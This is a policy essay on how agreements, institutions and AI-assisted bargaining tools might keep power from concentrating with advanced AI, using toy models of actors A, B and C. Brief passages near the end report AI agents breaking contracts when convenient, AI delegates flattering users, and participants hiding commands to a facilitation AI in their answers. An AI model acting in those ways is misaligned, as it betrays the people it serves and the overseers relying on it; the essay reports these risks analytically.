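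One possible rule is "finders keepers". Suppose A's capacity doubles every year while B's and C's grow by 20 per cent, and each actor claims stars in proportion to its capacity when settlement begins.

| Illustrative rule and starting date | Shares of A, B, C (per cent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Finders keepers, now | 50, 30, 20 | 0.38 |
| Finders keepers, after one year | 62.5, 22.5, 15 | 0.46 |
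| Finders keepers, after three years | 82, 11, 7 | 0.69 |
| Equal thirds, whenever settlement begins | 33, 33, 33 | 0.33 |

An auction would also favour whoever was richest at the time. Equal thirds would help C the most, but only if A respected the rule during the years when it could still take everything. After that, C could defend its own stars and wouldn't depend on A's promises.

### The realist objection

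Realists in international relations doubt that A would respect the rule even that long. Mearsheimer (1994) argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of world power. No state can be sure what the others intend, so each puts its own survival first. In his view, institutions matter "only on the margins".

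His example is NATO, the military alliance between North America and Western Europe. He accepts that it helped prevent a third world war, but attributes the peace to the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States used NATO to manage its side of that balance. When the Soviet Union collapsed, realists expected NATO to either disappear or rebuild itself around the new distribution of power.

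Mearsheimer also argues that states worry about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with others. Suppose a deal would add 3 units to A's 50 and 2 to C's 20. If A and C were the only powers, A's share of the total would fall from 71.4 to 70.7 per cent, and A might refuse. With B and its 30 units included, A's share rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent and C's from 20 to 21, both at B's expense. As the political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1991, relative gains are therefore less of an obstacle when there are more than two powers. But the third power may try to prevent the deal.

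### How elites offset new political rights

Inside a country, too, rules can stay in force but fail to shift power. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) distinguishes de jure power, which comes from political institutions such as the right to vote, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. An elite that loses some de jure power can buy more de facto power, for example by bribing politicians, capturing parties or paying armed groups.

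In their model, an elite and a much larger group of citizens compete for control in every period. Whoever is stronger chooses the economic rules for that period and the political system for the next one. The citizens' strength varies randomly, because it is hard to predict when they will manage to organise, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. The elite's few members each gain enough from control that they are willing to pay for strength, whereas each citizen gains too little to do so.

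In a simplified example, suppose control is worth 20 units to A's owners, and each unit they spend buys one unit of strength. The citizens' strength averages 5 units and follows an exponential distribution, so it is usually low but occasionally very high. The owners do best by spending 6.9 units, which gives them control 75 per cent of the time. If new political rights add 3 units to the citizens' strength, the owners do best by spending 9.9 units, and they still win 75 per cent of the time. The rights make the owners spend 3 more units but don't give the citizens any more control.

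Stronger rights can even backfire, because an owner who thinks ahead also wants to avoid paying those 3 extra units next time, which makes winning now worth more. If the owners value the next period at 0.9 of the present one, they spend enough to win 78 per cent of the time under either political system. But if the rights are strong enough, offsetting them costs more than control is worth, and the owners give up. In the simple version, this happens once the rights add more than about 8 units.

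AI could raise this threshold by making spending on de facto power more effective. If each unit spent on surveillance or propaganda produced twice as much strength, the owners would win 87.5 per cent of the time, and the rights would have to add about 25 units before the owners gave up. But AI delegates might help citizens organise, which they can do only occasionally in the model.

The exact offset depends on special assumptions, such as the elite's money buying as much strength in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If it buys less, the new rights do help the citizens. In another version of the model, overthrowing democracy is harder than influencing its economic policy. Democracy can then survive for a long time while the elite gets the economic rules it wants, an outcome Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy".

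Their main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, the United States abolished slavery and gave former slaves the vote. Yet the South kept its large plantations and cheap, uneducated labour, because landowners and their allies made it hard for workers to leave, took away their votes and used violence, including lynching. The region stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century.

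Acemoglu and Robinson recommend changing several things at once. A reform is more likely to last if it also protects people from threats, stops the elite from capturing parties, and reduces what the elite can gain from control. A vote on its own might achieve little for A's workers, but it could achieve much more if combined with a secure income from the machines.

### The dispute over colonial institutions

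The same two economists, with Simon Johnson, are better known for evidence that early institutions have lasting effects. Their 2001 article *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* compared 64 former colonies. Europeans settled where they could survive and built institutions that protected property, but where diseases such as malaria killed many of them, few settled and the colonisers set up institutions for extracting wealth. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson found that colonies with higher settler mortality had weaker protection of property in the late twentieth century and were much poorer. They used the death rates to separate the effect of institutions on wealth from the effect of wealth on institutions.

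In 2012 the economist David Albouy found that 36 of the 64 countries in the data had death rates borrowed from other countries, and that the figures mixed soldiers on campaign with labourers and bishops. Once he accounted for these problems, the link between mortality and property rights was no longer reliable. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had discarded almost 60 per cent of their sample, and that their results became stronger when they limited the influence of extreme death rates.

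Edward Glaeser and colleagues had raised a separate objection in 2004, that settlers also brought their education and skills, which could explain later wealth even if the institutions had no lasting effect. More accurate death rates would not resolve this objection, so the study is suggestive at best about how much the early rules mattered.

It is also unclear what persisted. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, note that limits on rulers tend to last but many other institutions change often. Poorer countries switch between democracy and dictatorship and frequently replace their constitutions. In *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, they try to explain how the overall pattern of incentives can survive such changes. If a small elite stays in charge throughout, a realist could accept the colonial evidence and still say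 that power persisted and the rules followed it.

### What institutions add to power

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply to Mearsheimer that institutions matter in combination with power. They claim that the same balance of power would have led to different results without NATO, not that NATO could have kept the peace under all conditions. Institutions can give states information about what their rivals are doing, which reduces the need to prepare for the worst. They can also help states settle on one deal when several would work but each side prefers a different one.

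The reply also points to Mearsheimer's failed 1990 prediction that NATO would break up and the European Community would weaken once the Soviet threat had gone. Both were expanding five years later, and NATO grew from 16 members in 1990 to 32 in 2024. This counts against the prediction but less clearly against realism. Mearsheimer also allowed that NATO might rebuild itself around the new distribution of power, and a theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to test.

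Keohane and Martin also ask why states would spend so much on institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer to believe in institutions. Ruggie, another political scientist who replied to Mearsheimer, writes that American leaders after 1945 wanted both a favourable balance of power and certain institutions, and that realists opposed the institutions.

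Some of the better evidence concerns small, technical rules. Keohane and Martin cite Ronald Mitchell's finding that rules about the kinds of tanks ships may use greatly reduced deliberate oil spills at sea. They also describe how other members of the European Community agreed to sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982, partly because Britain could link the issue to the Community's budget. Britain could not have made that link without the Community.

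These cases show that institutions can change what states do, but not that they can restrain a state on a matter of survival. Keohane and Martin suggest looking for times when power has shifted quickly while an institution stayed the same. If the institution only reflected power, it should soon have changed or become irrelevant.

### Why a victor might bind itself

A strong actor may also want rules that will protect it when it is weaker. In *After victory*, Ikenberry studied the settlements that followed major wars and argued that the resulting order depended on whether the winners could commit themselves and restrain their power. According to Roland's (2003) review, he favoured "constitutional" orders, which have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

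Suppose A can take 15 units a year from a shared market for ten years, until B and C catch up and leave it with 5 a year for the next twenty. A gets 250 units in total. If A writes a rule that gives it 10 units a year for all thirty years, and the others keep to it, A gets 300. If A values all thirty years equally, it does better on average by writing and following the rule as long as there is more than a 50 per cent chance that B and C will keep to it after they catch up.

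This reasoning works only if A expects to decline. After 1945 the United States could foresee that Europe and Japan would recover. An actor whose AI research is pulling further ahead every month might expect never to be weak again, and would then have nothing to insure against. C therefore benefits from uncertainty about who will lead, but that uncertainty may not last long.

Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of restraint but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) bind their strongest members. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After Victory*, revisited his argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China. The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 without the explicit approval of the UN Security Council, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of his theory.

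### The veto, the League and the WTO

The UN Security Council comes close to the test that Keohane and Martin proposed. Since 1945, Britain, China, France, Russia (originally the Soviet Union) and the United States have each had a veto over its main decisions. Britain and France have since lost their empires, and Germany and Japan, which lost the war, now have larger economies than either. UN membership has grown from 51 countries to 193. The veto has survived these changes because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five, so each can block the removal of its own veto.

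A realist could point out that all five permanent members have nuclear weapons and that the veto is worth less than it seems. It can stop the Council from acting, but states and alliances can still act alone. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's approval. Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and other countries armed Ukraine anyway. If C had such a veto, C might keep it for a century while A made the important decisions elsewhere.

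The League of Nations, founded in 1920, depended on its members to punish aggressors. The United States never joined. In 1933, Japan left after the League refused to accept its conquest of Manchuria, and Germany withdrew too. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, members imposed sanctions but left out oil, and they dropped the sanctions once Italy had won. The League failed there even though Britain and France together were stronger than Italy. They wanted Italy's help against Germany, and enforcing the rule against aggression would have put that help at risk.

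The WTO, founded in 1995, had a much better record of enforcement because its Appellate Body could issue final rulings on trade disputes. But members appoint its judges by consensus, so the United States was able to block new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their authority. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals, so a country that loses a case can avoid a binding ruling by appealing. The European Union, China and other members set up a substitute for disputes among themselves in 2020, which suggests that they still valued the rule after its most powerful backer had abandoned it.

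Requiring unanimous consent has preserved the UN Security Council veto but let a single country disable the WTO's Appellate Body. The veto continues unless all the permanent members agree to end it, so any one of them can keep it in place. The Appellate Body stops working if WTO members don't all agree to appoint new judges.

Joining an institution doesn't necessarily make a rising power accept its rules. *The Outsiders*, an essay on states that want to overturn the existing order, argues that membership helped China and Russia find allies, gain leverage over trading partners and win legitimacy. It also argues that institutions can influence which strategies such states choose. If A joins an institution with B and C, then B and C may therefore be better able to predict how A will compete, but still unable to stop it.

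### Signs that a rule will last

One of the easiest signs to check in advance is what happens when the actors disagree. If A, B and C share a court, A can close it by refusing to appoint anyone when the judges' terms run out, but not if the judges serve until all three agree on replacements.

A rule is also more fragile if it requires repeated payments than if it transfers something once. C can defend a star system it already holds, or run chips already in its own data centres. But if A promises to pay C 5 units every year, A may stop once it has less to lose by breaking the promise. The promise would be more likely to last if it tied the payment to something A will still need after it has grown.

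Another sign is how easily a strong actor can get around the rule without breaking it. A seat for C on a joint council achieves little if A can bribe C's delegate, control the information the council receives, or settle matters privately with B. Monitoring for these tactics makes the rule harder to get around, but it has to improve as fast as A's tactics do.

Past obedience can be misleading. A rule may have lasted for years only because it never required the strongest actor to do anything it disliked. Better evidence would be a dispute in which that actor accepted a real loss even though it was already strong enough to ignore the ruling.

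## Agreeing to share power before the leader is known

The best time to agree on a rule for sharing power may be before anyone knows who will lead, because revising a rule is much harder once one actor is strong enough to ignore the others. A country that might still lose a race to superintelligence has a selfish reason to promise to share power if its rivals promise the same, but it has little reason to share once it has won. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China, each of which might prefer a guarantee of 20 per cent of all power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything.

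### Insurance against losing

Suppose two rivals are equally likely to win a race for 100 units of resources, and the loser gets nothing. Each values resources at the square root of their amount, so four times as much is only twice as good. Winning is worth √100 = 10, so an even chance of winning is worth 5. A guaranteed half is worth √50, or about 7.1, so both would gain by signing a binding agreement before the race to split the resources equally. Either would accept as little as 25 units, because √25 = 5.

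If one rival pulls ahead and has a chance p of winning, its expected utility from the race is 10p, the same as from receiving 100p² units for certain. For the other rival, the equivalent amount is 100(1 − p)² units. The two can bargain over whatever remains of the 100 units after subtracting both amounts.

| Leader's chance of winning (per cent) | Least the leader would accept | Most its rival would concede | Room for a deal |
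|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 36 | 84 | 48 |
| 80 | 64 | 96 | 32 |
| 90 | 81 | 99 | 18 |
| 99 | 98 | 99.99 | 2 |

If the leader values resources by their square root, it refuses an equal split once its chance of winning passes 71 per cent, though it might still accept a larger share. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that sharing would be in America's own interest, because 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. With square-root values, taking that deal makes the leader 12 per cent better off, whereas a leader with even odds would be 41 per cent better off taking a sure half. For a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning, the equivalent gain is less than 3 per cent, and it could easily decide that sharing isn't worth the trouble.

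Linear values leave no room for a deal. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would demand 80 units and its rival 20, so neither could gain. This is a problem for deals with anyone who wants as many galaxies as possible. It may also apply to shareholders, who can spread their money over several AI companies and don't much mind which one wins.

Overconfidence is less likely to prevent a deal when values are not linear. If both rivals believe they have a 65 per cent chance of winning, each demands 42 units and they can still agree. If both believe they have a 75 per cent chance, each demands 56 units and they can't. With linear values, any overconfidence would prevent a deal.

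If the chances of A, B and C match their 50, 30 and 20 per cent of capacity, they would accept as few as 25, 9 and 4 units, a total of 38, which leaves 62 to share. The total matches the concentration index of 0.38 because both are sums of squared shares, so the more unequal the actors' chances, the less they can gain from insurance. But if A's capacity doubled every year while the others' grew by 20 per cent, and the chances changed with the shares, A would stop accepting an equal third after about seven months, and half of everything after about 21 months.

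### A promise between the United States and China

In the simplest proposal, each of two parties promises to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests agreeing in advance on what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed threshold, both sides could keep claiming that nothing unusual had happened yet.

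Forethought describes a more ambitious version, in which China lets the United States go through the explosion in AI research alone, in return for a guaranteed share. The United States could then slow down at dangerous moments without fear of China overtaking it. The two sides would check compliance by tracking computing power, AI researchers or both.

The weak point is the commitment problem, since the winner could break the agreement and keep everything. This problem is worse in the second version because China would give up its chance of winning before it received anything. In the simpler version, each side keeps its own AI programme until the race is over.

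The same reasoning applies within a country. Today nearly everyone in the United States might agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could use AI to do so, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could make a similar promise about money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms commit, before any of them has a serious prospect of extremely large profits, to donating part of such profits. What a firm would owe depends on its profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world product, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that.

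In the paper's example, a firm earns 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when world product is 268 trillion. It owes 24 billion on the second band and 464 billion on the third, a total of 488 billion. If the firm had only a 1 per cent chance of such profits when it signed, the expected cost in present money would be about 650 million dollars, by the paper's estimate. That is roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If the firm waited to sign until its chance was 50 per cent, the expected cost would be 50 times as high, and higher still because the payment would be discounted over fewer years.

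The low initial cost also matters legally. American company directors must act in the company's interests, but courts judge their decisions by what they knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which can be reasonable pay when granted even if they later turn out to be worth billions.

Enforcement would depend on contract law, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms could use loopholes or refuse to pay. A law student's post, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, explains why English courts might not stop them. If a firm broke the contract before it had earned the windfall, a judge might rule that the lost donations were too speculative to compensate. The firm could also sell its technology to a buyer that hadn't signed. If the firm in the example expected a 30 per cent chance of having to pay the full 488 billion, its expected cost of breaking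 the contract would be 146 billion plus legal fees.

The post suggests promising a unique class of shares instead of money, because a court is more likely to order a firm to hand over something that nobody can buy elsewhere. Using shares could also change how much power the clause transfers. In the example, the firm donates less than 10 per cent of its profits and keeps full control of its AI, whereas voting shares would give the recipients some say in how the firm used the AI.

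Taxes could raise more money, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. But a firm can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money it pays can go to people in other countries.

### Intelsat and a shared AI project

Governments could instead build the technology together, as they did with communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so the United States couldn't make them without some European support.

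The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The members began to renegotiate them in 1969, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent. The agreements also provided for COMSAT, an American company, to hand over management of the network.

This is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes give up votes on schedule. But the United States had less at stake than it would with advanced AI, because nobody could have used Intelsat to take over the world. Armed forces also had their own satellite systems. Intelsat was meant to win influence in developing countries, which had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

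Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, adapts the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced AI models outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that obey the rules, including non-members, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

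Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders would together have just enough, with 67 per cent. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds, and could make major decisions alone too.

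The allies' protection therefore comes from a second condition, that two thirds of the founding members must also agree. The note's main proposal includes this condition, but its draft treaty leaves it out, which could turn a shared project into an American one.

The proposed physical safeguards don't depend on votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. The project would also encrypt the models' weights and split them among the founding countries, so that using them would require the consent of two thirds of those countries. These safeguards work only if the United States can't secretly copy the weights or disable the switches first.

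The other countries could offer money, skilled people and a secure supply of chips in return for their seats. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or build a rival project. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely now, but expects countries to behave differently if they believe they are about to lose all their power.

### Moving the machines

Some proposals would change who has the hardware without waiting for a treaty. Longview Philanthropy wants allied democracies to build more computing capacity, so that no single country holds all of it. Countries could also make more of their own chips. According to Forethought, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building factories in Germany and Japan, and both countries could add factories for the most advanced chips. Factories take years to build, so those who already have them would have considerable bargaining power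 early in an intelligence explosion.

The location of data centres can affect a deal even if their ownership stays the same. In the earlier case, A, B and C would keep 30, 18 and 12 units after a war, and a deal gives them 43.3, 31.3 and 25.3. If A puts some of its data centres in C's territory, and C could switch off 6 more of A's units in a conflict, A would keep only 24 units after a war. The deal then gives them 39.3, 33.3 and 27.3.

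This arrangement needs no trigger, and the host's police can enforce it. But chips soon become obsolete, so a host that depends on A for replacements has leverage for only a few years. A might also be able to disable the chips remotely. Longview's second aim, to keep the democracies well ahead of authoritarian rivals, would spread power among the democracies but widen their lead over other countries.

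### Claims in space

Energy and materials in space could turn a short lead on Earth into a permanent one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to the expansion of Russia, which used a temporary military advantage to grow its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. States could ban large claims to space resources, require international approval for them, or agree on rules that apply only once, for example, the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

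Governments can more easily agree to a rule that they don't expect to apply for a long time. Forethought reports that governments don't take rapid expansion into space seriously, presumably because they don't expect it for decades. A clause requiring international agreement for claims outside the solar system might therefore meet little resistance. But few officials have a reason to work on such a clause while they don't take the expansion seriously.

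The other states would have to enforce the agreement. A clear rule would help them recognise a violation and act together while they were still strong enough to stop it. It is currently unclear which private uses of space resources would break the Outer Space Treaty, and American policy is very permissive towards private extraction.

### Several hands on the off-switch

States could also keep the ability to stop each other's AI projects. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a form of deterrence, each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missile strikes on data centres. A multi-sovereign version would add an international organisation that kept most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure places. The organisation and every member state could monitor the work there and halt it if it passed an agreed limit.

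Letting any one member stop the work goes further than a treaty because C could act without persuading anyone first. It also lets every member obstruct or blackmail the rest. If each of ten members has a 2 per cent chance a year of stopping the work for a bad reason, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 18 per cent a year. Requiring two members to agree would nearly eliminate shutdowns caused by independent mistakes, but C would then need a partner to stop A.

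Hidden projects are the other weak point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in early 2025 that better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, and that improvements after training added another factor of three. If both trends continued for two years, a secret cluster could then match today's declared cluster with about one eightieth of the hardware. The declared cluster would have improved too, but the secret one could still break a limit on dangerous capabilities.

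Even perfect deterrence between states would leave the distribution of power inside them unchanged.

### Bargaining as a group

Weaker parties can sometimes get better terms by acting together. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States about a shared project. Whether they should negotiate as a group depends on how easily the United States could replace each of them.

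Suppose A buys a component from three countries, any two of which could supply all it needs. None of them can gain by threatening to stop selling alone. If all three stopped, A would lose 9 units and they would lose nothing, so under Nash's rule they could get 4.5 units together. But if A needs all three, each already has a strong threat of its own. They may then do worse by combining their claims, as B and C did when they negotiated as one. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, so it may have less to gain from a joint negotiating team than a country that only hosts data centres.

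People who produce information are like the three replaceable suppliers, because an AI company loses little if one journalist refuses to let it use her articles. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing, so most of its value goes to whoever has the computing power to exploit it.

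Vincent and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that would negotiate for large groups of journalists, researchers, artists or ordinary users. The terms could cover payment, reporting and limits on how companies use the data. Governments would have to confirm that this is legal, since competition law often forbids sellers from agreeing on prices. Vincent and colleagues think regulation alone would be slow and vulnerable to lobbying. They also doubt that freely available models would spread power enough, because using them profitably takes capital.

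The intermediaries can enforce their terms only if AI companies can't get the same data another way. Companies have already copied much of the public internet, so a data strike would mostly affect new material. It would also put little pressure on companies if AI systems could produce equally useful data themselves.

AI researchers may have a stronger threat, but for a shorter time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that they form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs.

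### What leaders agreed in 2026

None of the main agreements of 2026 promises anyone a share of future power. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies keep to it, outsiders may learn more about what they do, but the same people will still control the models.

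In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

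Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

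Neither account describes any inspection or penalty. A rule requiring human involvement in military decisions could still affect who holds power inside each country, because a person can refuse an illegal order. But one officer approving thousands of AI decisions might satisfy the rule's wording, and would be a much weaker check than an army of people.

The measure with the clearest legal force was unilateral. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China objected and threatened countermeasures.

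This rule, unlike the dialogue, directly affects who can use computing power. It also shows how a country could host data centres and still depend on another government for its next shipment of chips. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that some analysts think the three Trump–Xi meetings held by then had produced little for the United States. A fourth was due in Miami in December.

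Talks like these could still make a larger deal easier to reach. A government that has used an incident channel for a year knows whom to call and how honestly the other side answers. But the export rule suggests that the United States is also trying to improve its odds, and in the square-root example, better odds make a leader less willing to share power.

### Agreeing too early

Rules agreed early can make a bad distribution of power hard to change. The shared AI project would give the United States a majority because it leads in AI now, and the ban on training AI outside the project would make it hard for anyone else to catch up. It would also protect whichever companies won the first contracts. Forethought acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks a fairer project may not be feasible.

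People who sign an agreement early may also word it poorly. The Outer Space Treaty, which has lasted nearly 60 years, repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system contain vastly more resources than the Moon.

Waiting also has a downside, though, because A's share keeps growing if nobody agrees on anything. Even a poor deal can be better for a weak actor than the race. A 20 per cent chance of winning 100 units gives C an expected utility of 2. A guaranteed 10 units, half the 20 it would win on average, would give it about 3.2.

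Expiry dates could make early mistakes less permanent. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Since AI could fit decades of change into a few years, laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation has been used. Expiry dates seem most useful where people don't yet know what a good rule would be, as with the rights of AI systems.

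However, a share that expires gives weak protection. Suppose A, B and C agree to take a third each for only three years, and A keeps outgrowing the others. By the end, A would have an 82 per cent chance of winning everything and would refuse any share below about 68 units. The shared AI project has a similar problem. Its members would have to replace the first treaty within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If they developed AGI before they renegotiated, the United States might no longer need its allies. Intelsat's members, by contrast, renegotiated while the United States still needed the others' cooperation.

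C's minimum share should therefore never expire, while the members could review voting rules, contracts and technical limits every few years. As with the UN veto and the WTO's judges, the result would depend heavily on what happens if the members disagree. If the old terms lapse, A can wait for the deadline and then dictate new ones.

Scheduled revision does little for those without a seat when the review begins. The shared AI project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for countries, with half divided equally and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9 per cent of the equity.

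Founders could be more generous. Suppose a fourth actor, D, has a 2 per cent chance of winning the race. With square-root values, D would trade that chance for as little as 0.04 of the 100 units, so giving it a whole unit would make it far better off while taking little from the others. But D's small chance also means that A, B and C lose almost nothing by leaving it out.

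## Building tools for negotiation, monitoring and arbitration

Founders may leave out small actors like D partly because every extra party makes a negotiation longer and more expensive. Many other good deals fail because the parties never find each other, won't reveal what they want, or can't check whether the other side is complying. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six AI tools that could reduce these problems.

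To see how the tools fit together, suppose A needs electricity for a new data centre and C has some to spare (all figures for A, B and C are illustrative). A would gain 12 units from the electricity, and C would lose 4 by supplying it. C would also like some of A's chips, which are worth 6 units to C and 3 to A. But C fears that A will use the data centre to train military AI, which would harm C by 9 units and benefit A by only 2.

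A deal that allows military training would add 4 units in total, while a deal that bans it would add 11. But A doesn't want to admit how badly it needs electricity, and C doesn't want to admit how much it fears the training, because the other side could use this information to demand better terms.

### Finding a partner and settling what to ask for

A and C first have to notice that they could help each other. In Forethought's design for background networking, an AI system builds a private profile of what each user wants and can offer, based on their messages, searches or a short interview. It then searches a shared registry for matches and shows each side only enough to decide whether to talk. Current models could probably do this, but privacy is a serious problem. Companies and states can use the profiles for surveillance if many people can see them, but if nobody can, criminals can use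 the system to find partners unnoticed.

C's ministries, power companies and towns also have to agree on what C should ask for. With fast facilitation, they wouldn't have to hear everyone in turn. An AI system interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, works out where they agree and disagree, and proposes a decision. People approve it or object, and the system revises it. Forethought considers this fairly feasible because the Habermas Machine already does part of the job, but it isn't clear whether current models can accurately map a debate as it happens. Participants might also lie, or hide commands to the system in their answers. Publishing the answers would help others catch this, but C wouldn't want A to read them.

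### Searching for a deal in private

In automated negotiation, A and C each tell an AI delegate what they want. The delegates talk to a neutral mediator, a separate AI system run by a trusted third party. The mediator looks for deals that both sides would like, without passing on their secrets. It might propose trading electricity for chips, a ban on military training, and a payment of 3.5 units from A to C. Each side would then gain 5.5 units. A would learn that C wants the ban, but not how much C would have paid for it.

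This deal would raise C's share of total capacity from 20 to 23 per cent and lower B's from 30 to 27, while A's would stay at 50. The concentration index would still round to 0.38.

The mediator makes it safer to reveal secrets, but each side can still gain by lying. If C claims that the electricity would cost it 8 units instead of 4, and the mediator splits the apparent gain evenly, C really gains 7.5 units and A only 3.5. If both exaggerate enough, the mediator finds no deal.

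No design can remove this problem completely. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some good trades must fail when only the seller knows what the item costs them and only the buyer knows what it is worth to them. If the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 units, a mediator that doesn't subsidise the two does best by arranging only the trades that gain at least 2.5 units, which captures 84 per cent of the possible gains. Forethought therefore aims for a mediator that makes lying rarely worthwhile, or makes it hard to tell when lying would help.

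People can already try automated negotiation on small matters, such as the temperature of an office. High-stakes talks would need security that doesn't exist yet. Developers also don't know how to make sure that an AI delegate serves its user's real interests instead of telling the user what they want to hear.

A and C would also have to agree on a mediator. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of games for testing cooperation between AI agents, the players do this by proposing mediators and then choosing one by approval voting, in which each player marks every proposal it would accept.

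### Writing terms that last

The parties then need a precise text. "Military AI" could be read to include a model that steers delivery drones, so a drafting tool should flag the phrase and get both sides to confirm one meaning before they sign. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that an outside authority can enforce an agreement correctly only if it knows what the parties agreed. The parties could write the contract in ordinary language or as a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms automatically.

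Current AI agents are not very good at writing or keeping contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that their contracts were worth less than those of a simple program that made gradual concessions, and that they failed to plan for different circumstances. They also broke contracts when it was convenient. Instructions that forbade this or stressed future dealings made the agents more reliable, but often with a large loss of value. The paper concludes that reliable compliance will probably need real institutional incentives.

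The ability to rewrite a contract can also discourage investment. Suppose C can make a part for 2 units that is worth 4 to A. If C first spends 5 units adapting the part to A's data centre, it will be worth 12. They sign an option for A to buy the adapted part for 9. Once C has spent the 5 units, A can decline the option and offer 7 instead. C accepts because it can't recover what it spent, but the 7 units only cover its costs of adapting and making the part. If C expects this, it won't adapt the part, and both lose the gains they would have made under the original option.

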